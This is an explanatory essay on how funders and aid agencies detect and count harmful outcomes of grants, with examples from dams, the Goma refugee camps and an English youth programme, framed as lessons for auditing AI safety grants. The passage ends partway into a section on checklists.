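# Counting Harmful Outcomes in Philanthropy and Aid, and What It Offers Audits of AI Safety Grants

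## What a harmful outcome is and who is expected to count it

Private foundations and government aid agencies spend much of their money through other organisations, which use it to run clinics, lend to farmers, teach children or do research. Some of these grants, though intended to improve lives, leave some people worse off than they would have been without the funding. This is a harmful outcome. To identify one, a funder has to find out what happened to people, including those the programme was not meant to serve, and estimate what would have happened to them without it. Ordinary grant paperwork contains some information about what happened but almost none about what would have happened otherwise.

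### Four results that funders call failure

When a grant disappoints, its funder may call it a failure without saying what went wrong, and the word covers several different results. For example, a foundation might pay a contractor to drill twenty wells, and the contractor might drill four and spend the rest of the money on vehicles and salaries. That money is wasted, and the villages without a well are no better or worse off than they would have been without the grant. A tutoring charity might do everything it promised and still have a null result, meaning that evaluators detect no difference between its pupils' exam results and those of similar pupils without a tutor.

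Suppose next that a new clinic treats thousands of patients well, but hires the district hospital's only two surgical nurses, so the hospital has to cancel operations. The cancelled operations are a harmful side effect. Side effects are one kind of unintended effect, meaning a consequence, good or bad, that was not among a programme's aims. A programme can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a road-safety charity pays for driving lessons in secondary schools, and pupils who take them get their licences a year sooner, drive more, and have more crashes than they would otherwise have had.

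Only the clinic and the driving lessons clearly left anyone worse off. A harmful outcome is defined by comparison with making no grant at all, so the wells grant doesn't count as harmful just because the money might have helped someone else instead. A better use of the money nearly always exists, so counting missed opportunities as harm would mean calling nearly every grant harmful.

A null result can hide harm. If tutoring raised the marks of half the pupils by five points and lowered the marks of the other half by five, perhaps because the sessions clashed with lessons those pupils needed more, the average change would be zero. The evaluators would report no detectable effect even though half the class was worse off.

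A funder would also have to look for side effects and reversals in different places. Given a sound comparison, a reversal appears in the outcome the programme was supposed to change, which in the example is crashes. The cancelled operations, a side effect, appear only in the hospital's records, which the clinic has no reason to collect.

### The counterfactual

A sound comparison sets what happened against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook on studies of this kind, writes the effect of a programme as

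α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome of interest, such as income or height, and P records whether the person took part (1) or did not (0). The difficulty lies in the second term. One of the handbook's examples is a small girl whose mother receives a cash transfer in return for taking her to regular health checks. Anyone can measure the girl's height at the age of three. Nobody can measure the height she would have reached at three if her mother had received nothing.

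The usual shortcut is to put the "before" figure in place of the missing one. The World Bank handbook calls this a "counterfeit" counterfactual and illustrates it with a scheme that lends poor farmers money for fertiliser. They harvest 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare in the year before the scheme and 1,100 in the year after it starts, so a before-and-after comparison credits the loans with 100 kilograms. If the second year brought a drought, the farmers would have harvested less than 1,000 without the loans and the true effect is larger than 100. If growing conditions improved, the true effect is smaller. A few invented figures, added to that example, carry the point over to harm:

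| Weather in the second year | Yield before | Yield after | Yield without the loans | Before-and-after comparison | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | +100 | +100 |
| Very good | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | +100 | −50 |
| Drought | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | −100 | +100 |

In very good weather, the loans reduce the average farmer's yield by 50 kilograms per hectare, perhaps because borrowers plant late while they wait for the fertiliser to arrive. The funder sees yields rise by a tenth and renews the grant. In the drought year, the loans save 100 kilograms per hectare, but the funder sees yields fall and may well close a scheme that was protecting people. Norec, the Norwegian government's agency for exchange programmes, makes the same point about whole countries. It warns that a bad trend does not show that aid has failed, because aid may have prevented something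 worse, but adds that aid may also have contributed to the decline.

Evaluators estimate the missing term from a group of people who did not take part but resemble those who did. The World Bank handbook requires the two groups to be alike on average, likely to respond to the programme in the same way, and equally exposed to other programmes. Comparing people who signed up with people who chose not to usually breaks the first condition. If mainly struggling farmers borrow, borrowers will look poorer than their neighbours, and evaluators will blame the loans for a gap that already existed. Even a perfect comparison group gives only an average effect, so evaluators could measure a gain of 100 kilograms when a few farmers lost their crop and defaulted on the loan.

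Comparing conditions before and after a programme works for results close to its own activities, as explained in *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, a guidance note from the Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG) of the multilateral development banks. If a village had no well last year and has one now, an evaluator doesn't need a comparison group to attribute the well to the programme. The method is less reliable for later results such as disease, income or crime, which many other things also affect, and harm to people tends to be among these.

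Estimating a counterfactual also costs money, and Norec concedes that in many cases it is impractical. Evaluators then often settle for contribution analysis. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines this as checking whether a programme helped to bring about an observed result by verifying its theory of change, the planned chain of steps from activity to goal. Evaluators who follow the planned steps may miss harm that happened outside them.

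### Who reports to whom

In private philanthropy, money passes from a donor to a foundation, then to a grantee, and then, as services, cash or research, to the people it affects. The grantee reports to the foundation's staff on the terms set by the grant agreement, and the staff report to trustees, who may be the donor and the donor's relatives. In the United States the foundation also files an annual tax form listing its trustees, employees, salaries and assets. It must pay out at least five per cent of its assets each year, and its running costs can count towards that. None of these reports goes to the people the money affects or has to include anything they said.

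The political theorist Rob Reich, writing in Boston Review, explains why foundations face so little outside pressure. A company that sells something people dislike loses customers, and a politician whose policies people dislike can lose an election. A foundation gives its money away, so it operates "without consumers, competitors, or constituents". Someone who objected to what the Gates Foundation did with the 3.4 billion dollars it granted in 2011 had no product to stop buying and no official to vote out. American law also doesn't require foundations to evaluate their grants or to publish any evaluations they do. Reich adds that the public has a stake because tax relief on charitable giving cost the US Treasury an estimated 53.7 billion dollars in 2011.

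That leaves the grantees, who are closest to the people affected and the most likely to notice when something goes wrong, but who also want the next grant. In Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits*, a respondent to Reich who had interviewed nonprofits reported hearing many complaints about foundations. Almost none of them reached the foundations, because the nonprofits feared losing their current funder and frightening off others. This is one observer's field experience, not a survey, but the incentive is plain. It is probably stronger for harm than for ordinary complaints, since a grantee who reports harm is usually reporting on its own work.

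Another respondent, in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, thinks the charge that foundations are unaccountable is too formalistic. The respondent argues that informal mechanisms keep federal judges roughly in step with public opinion, even though they face neither voters nor customers. Foundations presumably care about their reputations, but informal pressure depends on what people already know, so a harmful side effect in a district that no journalist visits creates no pressure.

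Reich does not want to abolish foundations. He thinks their freedom from voters and markets lets them pay for long, risky experiments in social policy that governments and firms avoid. When an experiment fails, he writes, society has "presumably" learned something. That assumption holds only if somebody measured the result and published it, and by Reich's own account nobody has to do either.

Government aid passes through a longer chain, from taxpayers to a legislature, an agency, and then a contractor or foreign ministry, before it reaches anyone. Unlike the taxpayers, most of the people it affects live in another country and cannot vote in the donor's elections, so officials hear about harm from them only if somebody asks.

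### Progress reports, performance reviews and impact evaluations

A funder might learn what a grant did from three kinds of document, each covering different questions. The first is a progress report, which the grantee writes about its own activities. In the driving lessons case, the charity would report that 600 pupils took the course, that 540 of them passed their test, and that the money was spent as budgeted. The second is a performance review, which the funder's staff or a hired consultant might carry out. The reviewer would check whether the charity delivered what it agreed to, on time and at a reasonable price, and whether it met its targets. This is similar to what the OECD glossary calls a performance audit, which examines relevance, efficiency and effectiveness, while a financial audit checks compliance with rules. The programme would look excellent in both documents, and a reviewer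 might even commend it for getting pupils their licences so quickly.

An impact evaluation would compare crashes among pupils who had the lessons with crashes among similar pupils who did not. It is the only one of the three that could reveal that the lessons made things worse. The OECD counts any evaluation that identifies a programme's causal effects, by experiment or by other means, as an impact evaluation, but notes that some people reserve the term for studies with an explicit counterfactual. The narrower meaning is the useful one for finding harm.

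Norwegian aid rules, as Norec summarises them, require outside evaluators who are independent of those who planned and ran the programme, and require every evaluation to be published. This stops grantees from evaluating their own work, but it does not guarantee an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. An independent consultant may confirm only that the planned lessons took place. Norec says evaluation serves both control (did the money do what was agreed?) and learning (what should change next time?). These aims conflict when a programme may have caused harm, because a grantee that expects to be judged has good reason not to record bad results.

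### Merton and the OECD criteria

Social scientists had a theory of such results well before aid agencies had evaluation departments. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an article on why deliberate action often leads to results that nobody foresaw. He traced them to several causes. People act in ignorance, some of it unavoidable because nobody has the time and energy to investigate every possible consequence. People make errors, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider further consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act because their basic values demand it, without regard to consequences. And a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton added that an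 unforeseen consequence need not be a bad one.

*Unintended Effects in Evaluations of Norwegian Aid* (2014), a study commissioned by Norad, Norway's main aid agency, applies this to development work. In it, Henrik Wiig and Jørn Holm-Hansen suspect that the immediacy of interest has become more relevant as aid managers concentrate on short-term results. (They also credit Merton with sorting effects into positive, negative and perverse ones, but his 1936 article sorts causes instead.) They add two reasons why aid can go wrong. It brings money and goods into places where even modest sums attract great interest, so influential people may try to capture the resources and forget their purpose. Aid projects also hire away the most active local people, who might otherwise have started a business or a political campaign.

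Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, while aid agencies write of "unintended" ones, which can include harms that were foreseen. An engineer who knows that a reservoir will flood forty farms does not intend to ruin the farmers but does anticipate it, so a funder who counted only unanticipated harms would leave those farmers out.

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, officially asks aid evaluators to look for harm. The committee first set out its criteria for judging aid in 1991, defined them in 2002 and revised them in the OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019). The current criteria are relevance, coherence (how well a programme fits with others), effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Harm comes mainly under impact, which covers "significant positive or negative, intended or unintended, higher-level effects". The 2002 definition already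 included negative and unintended effects, but just under half of the evaluation briefs in Norad's study passed on the request to look for them.

The four bad results fall under different criteria. Wasted money counts under efficiency, which the OECD text ties to the cost of feasible alternatives. An evaluator would record both the null result and the reversal under effectiveness, as objectives not met, and could stop there without noting that only the reversal left people worse off. The 2019 revision added differences in results between groups to effectiveness, which would help in the case of the tutored class, where the average hid the students who did worse. Whether a side effect like the cancelled operations is recorded depends almost entirely on the impact criterion, which is optional. The OECD text says that evaluators should not apply the list mechanically, and that whether they cover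 a given criterion may depend on time, money or available data.

People whom the OECD consulted in 2018 disliked the word "beneficiaries", partly because it assumes that people are benefiting when they may not be. The committee kept the word and put alternatives, such as "affected people", in a footnote.

Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, now also face the question of who ends up worse off. Critics accuse some of their grants of acceleration, meaning that the grants made AI capabilities advance sooner or faster than they otherwise would have. If this is true of a grant meant to slow the AI race, its effect was a reversal, and most of the people exposed to it would never have heard of the grantee. Capabilities were advancing anyway, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a grant sped them up.

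## What "do no harm" asks of a funder

Before a funder can count harmful outcomes, it has to decide which ones it had a duty to prevent. Aid agencies usually answer with the phrase "do no harm", which can mean at least four things. It can mean never causing harm, or causing no harm the funder could have foreseen and avoided. It can mean causing no net harm, so that some people may lose if others gain more. Or it can mean harming no one without either getting their consent or compensating them.

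### One dam, four standards

Suppose a funder pays for an irrigation dam. It raises the incomes of 40,000 people downstream by 50 dollars each a year, but its reservoir floods villages, and the 2,000 people who live there each lose 600 dollars a year. The gains total 2 million dollars a year and the losses 1.2 million. A lower wall would have flooded half as many homes and reduced the gains downstream by a tenth. The table shows which standards each of four versions of this project meets.

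| What happens | Never harm | No avoidable harm | No net harm | Consent or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall, villagers get nothing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Low wall, villagers get nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High wall, villagers freely accept payment for half their losses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low wall, villagers get nothing, and a crop disease nobody could have predicted wipes out the gains downstream | No | Yes | No | No |

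A funder that wanted never to cause harm could build the dam only if it fully compensated every villager for their losses. The standard of avoidable harm is easier to meet but harder to define. The funder could have avoided all the flooding by not building, so "avoidable" has to mean avoidable without giving up the purpose, and somebody must decide how much irrigation is worth losing to save a village. "Foreseeable" also needs a duty to investigate, or a funder could excuse itself by never surveying the valley. The World Commission on Dams, an international body that reported in 2000, found that planners had often neither adequately assessed nor accounted for the social damage (quoted in World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report*). The commission estimated that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people.

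Whether a dam does net harm depends on which effects the funder counts. *Dams* (Duflo and Pande, 2007) estimated the effects of large irrigation dams in India. Governments choose where to build, so districts with dams may differ from those without for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the dams, the paper used the slope of rivers, which makes some districts more suitable for them. Rural poverty fell in districts downstream and rose in the districts where the dams stood. An earlier working paper by Duflo and Pande concluded that the dams were marginally cost-effective but had increased poverty overall, a claim missing from the abstract of the published article. If the working paper was right, a funder would find net harm by measuring poverty but not by comparing costs and benefits in money.

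According to Iraqi Civil Society's *Major points from the 2000 Report of the World Commission on Dams*, the Commission considered a "balance-sheet" approach to adding up costs and benefits unacceptable where they are very unequally shared. It demanded the affected people's "free, prior informed consent" or "demonstrable public acceptance", written into binding agreements, and reparations for people already suffering from existing dams, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000).

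Those two phrases are not equivalent, since a region can accept a dam that the families in the flooded valley reject. Consent is also hard to verify. Koch, in *Foreign Aid and Its Unintended Consequences*, writes of "blurred boundaries" between voluntary and involuntary resettlement, and a villager who signs because the valley will be flooded anyway has hardly consented. Compensation is easier to check but often incomplete. A summary of the Commission's findings by ICOMOS, an international heritage organisation, reports that dam projects invariably paid some compensation but frequently ignored part of the social damage. In their published results, Duflo and Pande similarly find that neither markets nor the state in India had made up for the losses.

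### The camps at Goma

The people who lose in the dam example are easier to find than those put at risk by aid to the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then eastern Zaire. That aid strengthened people who had just organised a genocide, and its possible victims included people in another country. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) uses minutes, faxes and interviews to reconstruct how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argued over what to do.

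Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of 800,000 to a million people, most of them Tutsi. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army defeated them, the extremists fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them, some under threat. Cholera broke out in the refugee camps around Goma in July, and aid agencies rushed in to fight it. Once the epidemic was under control, their staff found that the men responsible for the genocide were running the camps.

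The leaders profited from aid by exaggerating the number of refugees and keeping the surplus food. One aid coordinator told a newspaper that agencies were supplying Katale camp for 220,000 people when no more than 140,000 lived there, and that malnutrition still stood at 10 per cent. The leaders also took a cut of the wages that agencies paid to refugees, and they gained authority because agencies dealt with them when they needed someone to organise a camp. Meanwhile, militias trained recruits for a new war and killed refugees who wanted to go home.

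MSF consists of national sections that can act separately. In mid-October 1994 their coordinators agreed to spend six weeks pressing governments to act before considering withdrawal. But on 28 October the French section's board voted to leave all the camps within a month, and its teams left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December. One of its managers, Dominique Martin, explained that stolen food was a secondary issue, and that if theft were the only problem, a proper census would be reason enough to stay. The section could not accept lending legitimacy to killers by being there, and it recognised no obligation to help in every circumstance.

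The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. They argued that the refugees still needed care, that some forms of pressure remained untried, and that an organisation outside the camps could no longer report on them. Fiona Terry, who coordinated the French section's work in Tanzania, agreed with the moral case for leaving but doubted that it would achieve much, because international agencies there already supervised distribution to families and she expected other sections to take over the work. The Dutch section offered to, but the programme eventually went to another charity, Christian Outreach.

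Her objection depends on what happens after a charity leaves. If a replacement delivers the same services through the same leaders, the first charity's exit barely affects the refugees or the leaders' power. The main change is that the first charity is no longer involved. That may be enough for an organisation that wants never to cause harm itself, but it barely changes net harm unless the exit creates political pressure. The French section hoped for such pressure, but the UN Secretary-General reported that Western countries had refused to send troops.

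Staying also did some good, but not enough to settle the argument. In early 1995 the UN refugee agency registered refugees, which allowed food to go to families. The Belgian section's indicators improved between November and February, but it saw no major change from April. The leaders remained in control and unpunished. In an evaluation that May, the section asked whether it had helped create a monster and answered "probably, yes". The Belgian and Dutch sections decided in July to close their programmes and did so at the end of the year.

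None of the sections had measured the harm when they chose whether to stay. In an October 1994 memo to field teams, the Dutch section admitted it had no hard figures on how much aid was disappearing or whether the losses were making malnutrition worse. The sections had listed signs that would justify leaving, including clear diversion of aid to the military and open human rights violations. Both were widely reported within weeks, yet most sections stayed. In May 1995 the French section asked the others why they had stayed when their own criteria had not been met.

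### Anderson's method

Mary Anderson's book *Do No Harm: How Aid Can Support Peace – or War* (1999) looks for alternatives to continuing aid unchanged or withdrawing it. It came out of a project in which aid organisations compared their experience of working in conflicts. CDA, which ran the project, set out the method in seven steps in *The Do No Harm Handbook* (2004). An invented seed programme in a district where two groups have recently fought shows how the method works.

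1. **Find the dangerous conflict.** Staff identify which disputes have led to violence or might do so. Here it is a dispute over land between families who fled the war and families who stayed.
2. **List the dividers.** These are the things that set the groups against each other, such as the disputed fields and the memory of killings.
3. **List the connectors.** These are the things the groups still share, such as a weekly market and an irrigation canal that both maintain.
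4. **Break the programme into decisions.** Staff write down who gets seeds, who does the hiring, where the warehouse is and who owns it. In this case the seeds go to returning families, because they lost most, and a former commander rents out the warehouse.
5. **Ask how each decision affects the dividers and connectors.** Giving seeds only to returnees deepens the land dispute, and the rent enriches a man who may fight again.
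6. **Think of other ways to do the same work.** The agency could offer vouchers to poor families on both sides, to spend at the shared market, and rent a warehouse from the traders.
7. **Check the new plan.** Vouchers might push up seed prices for everyone else or attract robbers on market day, so staff repeat the analysis before adopting them.

In the fifth step, CDA asks staff to trace two things. The first is the effect of the resources. Armed groups may steal them, and one organisation estimated that militias had looted 400 million dollars' worth of aid in a single rampage. Resources can also shift local prices, favour one side, free up local supplies for fighters or make a leader look legitimate. The second is what CDA calls an implicit ethical message. For instance, an agency that hires armed guards for its food store implies that it is acceptable to use weapons to determine who gets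 food.

The method fits the standard of avoidable harm, since it asks staff to foresee damage and find another way of delivering the same help. It doesn't measure how much harm occurred. CDA deliberately speaks of "indications" instead of "indicators" to avoid suggesting scientific proof of causes, and trusts people on the spot to see fairly clearly how aid and conflict interact. This approach helps staff decide where to look, but it has the same weakness as any before-and-after comparison. CARE's *Do No Harm Framework* says that the analysis requires continuous monitoring of a community and adjustment as things change.

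CDA also maintains that the damage always comes from particular decisions within a programme, never from the whole programme, and that alternatives always exist. Goma is a difficult case for this claim. Registering families fixed part of the food problem, as one would expect from the method. But aid agencies could not remove the leaders, and the French section objected to any presence that helped keep them in power. A method for adjusting details needs to allow for cases where no adjustment within the agency's power is enough.

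### The norm as a set of rules

Anderson's method leaves the judgement to staff, whereas the World Bank turned the norm into conditions on its loans. Norad's study of unintended effects describes the Bank's policy of minimising environmental and social damage from its lending as the "do-no-harm" principle. The Bank's safeguard policies, which it recast in 2018 as an Environmental and Social Framework, apply the principle to areas such as pollution, habitats and resettlement. Borrowers must avoid moving people if they can and otherwise move as few as possible. They must also pay the replacement cost of lost land and houses and help people restore their livelihoods.

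These rules combine the standard of avoidable harm with a requirement to compensate. They mostly don't require consent, except from Indigenous peoples in certain circumstances, so a borrower can generally resettle an unwilling family if it compensates them. A family that believes a borrower has broken the rules can complain to a separate office.

Under the rules, borrowers should also aim to restore livelihoods at least to their level before the move or before the project began, whichever was higher. This benchmark uses past livelihoods as a substitute for the counterfactual. Suppose incomes across a region rise by 30 per cent in ten years while a resettled family only regains its old income. The borrower has met the benchmark, but the family is probably poorer than it would have been without the dam. A fixed baseline is easier to verify than an estimate of what might have happened, which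 is presumably much of its appeal to a lender.

### Objections to the norm

Taken literally, "do no harm" would forbid almost all aid, because almost any project hires people away from other work or raises a price for somebody. Koch's book has chapters on nine kinds of mostly negative side effects, from price changes to backlash. IREX, an international development organisation, has replaced "do no harm" with "do no (more) harm", which commits it to active steps to reduce damage.

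This objection defeats only the standard of never causing harm. A funder that adopts one of the other standards instead has to say which, because "we do no harm" sounds equally reassuring whether it means that the villagers agreed or only that the farmers gained more than the villagers lost.

Another objection is that the norm favours inaction. A foundation that made no grants would comply with it while people died of diseases the foundation could have paid to treat. CDA acknowledges that giving no assistance also has an impact, often a negative one, and therefore concentrates on giving it better. The norm is more defensible as a limit on how funders pursue their aims than as an aim in itself, because a foundation can observe it without helping anyone.

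Withdrawal is harder to deal with, because it can hurt people who have come to depend on a programme. A patient who received free medicine for five years and then lost it may still be better off than if the programme had never existed, but is worse off than if it had continued. A funder deciding whether to leave needs to compare leaving with continuing, rather than with never having started. If a government closed its own clinics because a charity had opened some, patients can also end up worse off than if the programme had never existed.

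The harm withdrawal causes depends on how badly people still need the programme and on who replaces it. When MSF France left Tanzania, Terry put malnutrition at 2 to 4 per cent among the refugees and about 7 per cent among local Tanzanians, according to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*. Other charities were ready to take over. A few months later the camps lost aid because donors had given the World Food Programme too little money. In March 1995, rations for 750,000 refugees around Goma fell to half the recommended minimum. Eighteen organisations warned, in a statement that Binet reproduces, that cutting off food would not send the refugees home and might increase violence.

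The aid cuts of 2025 were closer to the ration cuts than to MSF's departure. The United States froze most of its foreign aid that January, then cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. Several European donors were also reducing their budgets, so others were unlikely to fill the gap. Clinic closures and interruptions to drug supplies were soon visible, but the large death tolls published that year were mostly projections. Researchers estimated how many lives the programmes had been saving and calculated how many people would die if they stopped, with assumptions about how far governments and other donors would step in. These projections are reasonable warnings, but they are not counts of actual deaths. The cuts also made deaths harder to count by ending American funding for household surveys that many poor countries relied on for figures on child deaths.

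Because leaving can cause harm, an exit needs the same scrutiny as a new grant. This does not oblige a funder to stay forever, since that would have kept MSF in the camps whatever the leaders did. CDA's questions for planning a programme include how staff will know when it is finished and whether they have an exit strategy. MSF Holland's coordinator in Goma recalled that it gradually handed over most of its work between February and July 1995, mainly to CARE Australia, because the emergency had ended. His remaining staff were annoyed when headquarters then announced the closure as a protest.

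## Writing possible harms into the evaluation brief

A funder that has decided which harms it must prevent still needs someone to check whether they happened. It usually hires an outside evaluator and provides an evaluation brief that sets out the questions, methods, deadline and budget. Evaluators rarely have the time or money to pursue questions the funder didn't ask. The OECD criteria already direct aid evaluators to look for unintended effects, but most evaluators of Dutch and American aid haven't done so, and evaluators of Norwegian aid have mostly done so superficially.

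### Three reviews of aid evaluations

The largest of the three reviews is by Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing International Development Cooperation*. They collected 1,071 documents from the Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation archives and removed duplicates, briefs and unsuitable files, which left 644 evaluations from 2000 to 2020. They then used software to search for pairs of words in English and Dutch, such as "unintended" with "effect" or "perverse" with "incentive", and checked the matches by hand. About one evaluation in six had considered unintended effects carefully, and together these evaluations identified 177 effects. Koch (2021), in *A blind-spot mirror for evaluators*, reports that more than 40 per cent of the effects were positive, so the share of evaluations reporting a harmful effect was presumably below one in six.

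The team also read 90 evaluation briefs. In 59 of them, officials asked nothing about unintended effects, and in another 27 they asked only in general terms. The brief for an evaluation of Dutch aid to the Palestinian Territories, for example, included the question "What are unanticipated positive or negative consequences of the programme?" In only four briefs did officials name a specific effect to check. One of these concerned Dutch embassies' direct funding of local charities, and its writers listed problems that earlier analyses had found, such as charities paying more attention to donors than to the people they served.

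An evaluator who receives only the general question has to work out what might have gone wrong, where to look and how much of the budget to spend looking. Koch reports that evaluators who don't report side effects often say they don't know where to look, because the policy documents don't mention side effects either.

In Norad's study of 78 reports, Wiig and Holm-Hansen searched for five words, including "unintended" and "unexpected", and found at least one of them in the report or its brief in 36 cases. They then read all 78 reports and judged most of the discussion of unintended effects shallow. In one evaluation of cultural aid, the evaluators wrote that they could "only speculate" about side effects, and offered no evidence, not even a quotation from an interview.

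The study's other figures are hard to reconcile. The preface puts the share of briefs that asked about unintended effects at almost half, while the main text puts it below 40 per cent. A table in an annex implies that the keywords appeared in 44 reports or briefs instead of 36. In that table, evaluators mentioned unintended effects in 19 of the 31 cases (61 per cent) where the brief had raised them and in 13 of the 47 (28 per cent) where it had not. Small counting errors probably wouldn't erase that gap, but asking may not have caused it. Officials may ask more often when side effects are obvious, as in a war zone, and evaluators would be more likely to notice them there anyway.

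Radboud University's *Unintended Effects of International Cooperation* cites a review of USAID's evaluations which found that only 15 per cent paid attention to unintended effects. That figure matches the one from Koch's own review. The Norwegian keyword count was about three times as high, probably because it included passing mentions, though Koch writes that it matched his figure too. The US government closed USAID in July 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. Cancelling a programme usually ended its evaluation too, so in many cases nobody will find out what good or harm the programme did.

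### What the searches miss

A keyword search can exaggerate how much attention evaluators paid to harm, because a word like "unexpected" may refer to something else, such as the weather. Wiig and Holm-Hansen warn that their search did so, because most evaluators who used the words didn't go on to analyse anything. A search can also miss harm described in other words. In Pakistan, the Norwegian Refugee Council built one-room houses for refugees, and families put up an inner wall to separate men from women, which cut the women off from the only window. An evaluator could report this without writing "unintended". Checking matches by hand, as the Dutch team did, removes false matches but doesn't find reports that the search missed.

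A search of evaluation reports can't find harms that the evaluators missed. Koch's team found no case of nationalist backlash, in which local leaders win support by attacking foreign-backed causes such as women's rights, although academic researchers often describe it. Green (2021), in *The Top 10 unintended effects of international cooperation*, reports that the team counted 55 cases of positive chain reactions, the most of any effect, compared with 5 of migration and resettlement and 2 of conflict. People who have moved away are often absent when evaluators measure results, so a low count may mean that evaluators missed cases, and it is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

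Norad's study found that the more serious a side effect was, the less evaluators discussed it. Its most extreme example is Bagua in Peru, where nearly 50 people died in 2009 when police and soldiers clashed with indigenous protesters. According to the study, an activist with Norwegian funding had organised the protesters. None of the evaluations of Norway's forest programme mentioned that support for indigenous groups could contribute to violence. The study doesn't show that Norwegian money made the deaths more likely, but it argues that an evaluator should have asked whether it did.

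They suggest several reasons for this silence, drawing partly on their own work as evaluators. A controversial finding needs stronger proof and leads to more rounds of revision with the agency, which the evaluator's fee may not cover. Local people fear losing their funding, and some speak openly only if their remarks will stay out of the report. Programme officers may also regard some harm as an unavoidable result of doing good.

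The study's main recommendation is to name in the brief the kinds of side effect that evaluators should trace. In one of its cases, officials commissioning an evaluation of the Norwegian Refugee Council's programmes asked specifically about the effects of food vouchers. The evaluators checked in Somalia and found that people were not selling the vouchers on the street, as some had suspected they were. The question also seems to have prompted them to look at other practical matters, including the refugee housing. In another case, officials commissioning an evaluation of cultural and sports exchanges suspected that local leaders might demand sex from young people in return for a trip to Norway. The evaluators did not discuss this in the main report or in any of the country reports. Funders therefore need to name each possible harm and also require evaluators to report what they found about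 it.

### Building a dark logic model

Planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which money and activities should produce the intended result. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014), in *'Dark logic'*, propose identifying possible harms by drawing a second one that traces how the same activities could cause them. They applied the idea in retrospect to an English youth programme that Bonell had helped to evaluate.

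The government set up the Young People's Development Programme in 2004 to reduce teenage pregnancy and drug and alcohol misuse, and to improve results at school. It ran 27 pilot projects until March 2007. The intensive programme, which included education about sex and drugs, was for 13- to 15-year-olds whom professionals had judged vulnerable or at risk of pregnancy, substance misuse or exclusion from school. In *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England*, Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues followed 2,724 young people at 54 youth service sites, comparing participants with similar teenagers who received ordinary youth services. After 18 months, 16 per cent of the young women in the programme reported a pregnancy, against 6 per cent in the comparison group, according to CYP Now's *Youth project may have increased teenage pregnancies*.

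That is ten extra pregnancies for every hundred young women, if the programme caused the whole difference. It may not have, because the researchers matched the groups instead of assigning teenagers at random, and the professionals who referred young people to this intensive programme might have chosen those who worried them most. Still, a gap of that size is a good reason not to repeat the programme without a stronger test.

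The evaluators detected the problem because the programme was supposed to reduce pregnancy. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects* describes a similar case in education, in which a trial of Achievement for All, a British school improvement programme, found adverse effects on pupils' progress in reading. Comparing outcomes doesn't explain what caused such a reversal. Bonell and colleagues want evaluators to study the causes too, so that the next programme can avoid them. An evaluator in 2004 could have applied their three steps to the youth programme as follows.

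The first step is to think about how people might respond. Bonell and colleagues call this theorising the interaction of agency and structure, meaning people's choices and the circumstances that shape them. The programme brought together teenagers whom adults considered at risk. A girl with few sexually active friends might make several there, meet a boyfriend among them and come to see early sex as normal. Being selected might also affect how she saw herself, since adults had in effect told her they expected her to get pregnant. If sessions took her out of school, she might fall behind and see less reason to postpone having a child.

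Next, the evaluator studies similar programmes, using reciprocal translation (recognising the same process in studies that describe it in different words) and refutational translation (explaining why studies disagree). American researchers had already reported in the 1990s that group programmes for delinquent teenagers could make their behaviour worse, because the members approved of each other's rule-breaking. If another project had brought troubled teenagers together without making their behaviour worse, the evaluator would ask why. Perhaps it had mixed them with teenagers who were not in trouble.

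The third step is to ask local people how the plan might go wrong. Youth workers might know that older boys wait outside the building, or that evening sessions finish after the last bus. School nurses might already be worried about particular friendships. The teenagers could correct mistaken guesses, for instance by explaining that everyone invited already knew each other.

The evaluator can then turn each suspected route to harm into something to measure, at the start of the programme and again later.

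| Possible route to more pregnancies | What to ask or record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants make friends who are already having sex | Who their friends are, and where they met their partners | Pregnancies rise just as much among girls who made no new friends |
| Selection makes girls expect early motherhood | Whether they expect to be teenage mothers | Their expectations do not change |
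| Sessions take them out of lessons | School attendance and marks | Attendance is the same in both groups |

Most of this would have needed only a few extra questions in a survey the researchers were already running. The government could also have used the answers to decide what to change. If new friendships caused the pregnancies, it could have mixed the groups differently, and if selection caused them, it could have opened the programme to everyone.

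The harms in a dark logic model are only guesses until someone tests them, and Bonell and colleagues intend the model to inform measurement, not replace it. The list of harms can also grow without limit, because a team can imagine almost any harm from a programme. *Evaluating unintended consequences* notes that including such consequences makes it harder to set priorities for an evaluation, and that the people involved may disagree about them. Evaluators could reasonably start with harms that would be severe or irreversible, then add plausible ones that are cheap to measure. The grantee should contribute to the list but not control it, because it has a reason to leave out the most embarrassing possibilities.

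Some health researchers have adopted the method. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* drew up a dark logic model in advance for a trial of volunteer alcohol advisers. More recently, *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* used one to identify risks and unanswered questions in treating patients at home who would otherwise be in hospital.

### Three checklists

The alcohol team began with a checklist and used the three approaches to think through each harm on it. Starting from a checklist is easier than starting from nothing, but the choice of list affects which harms people think of.

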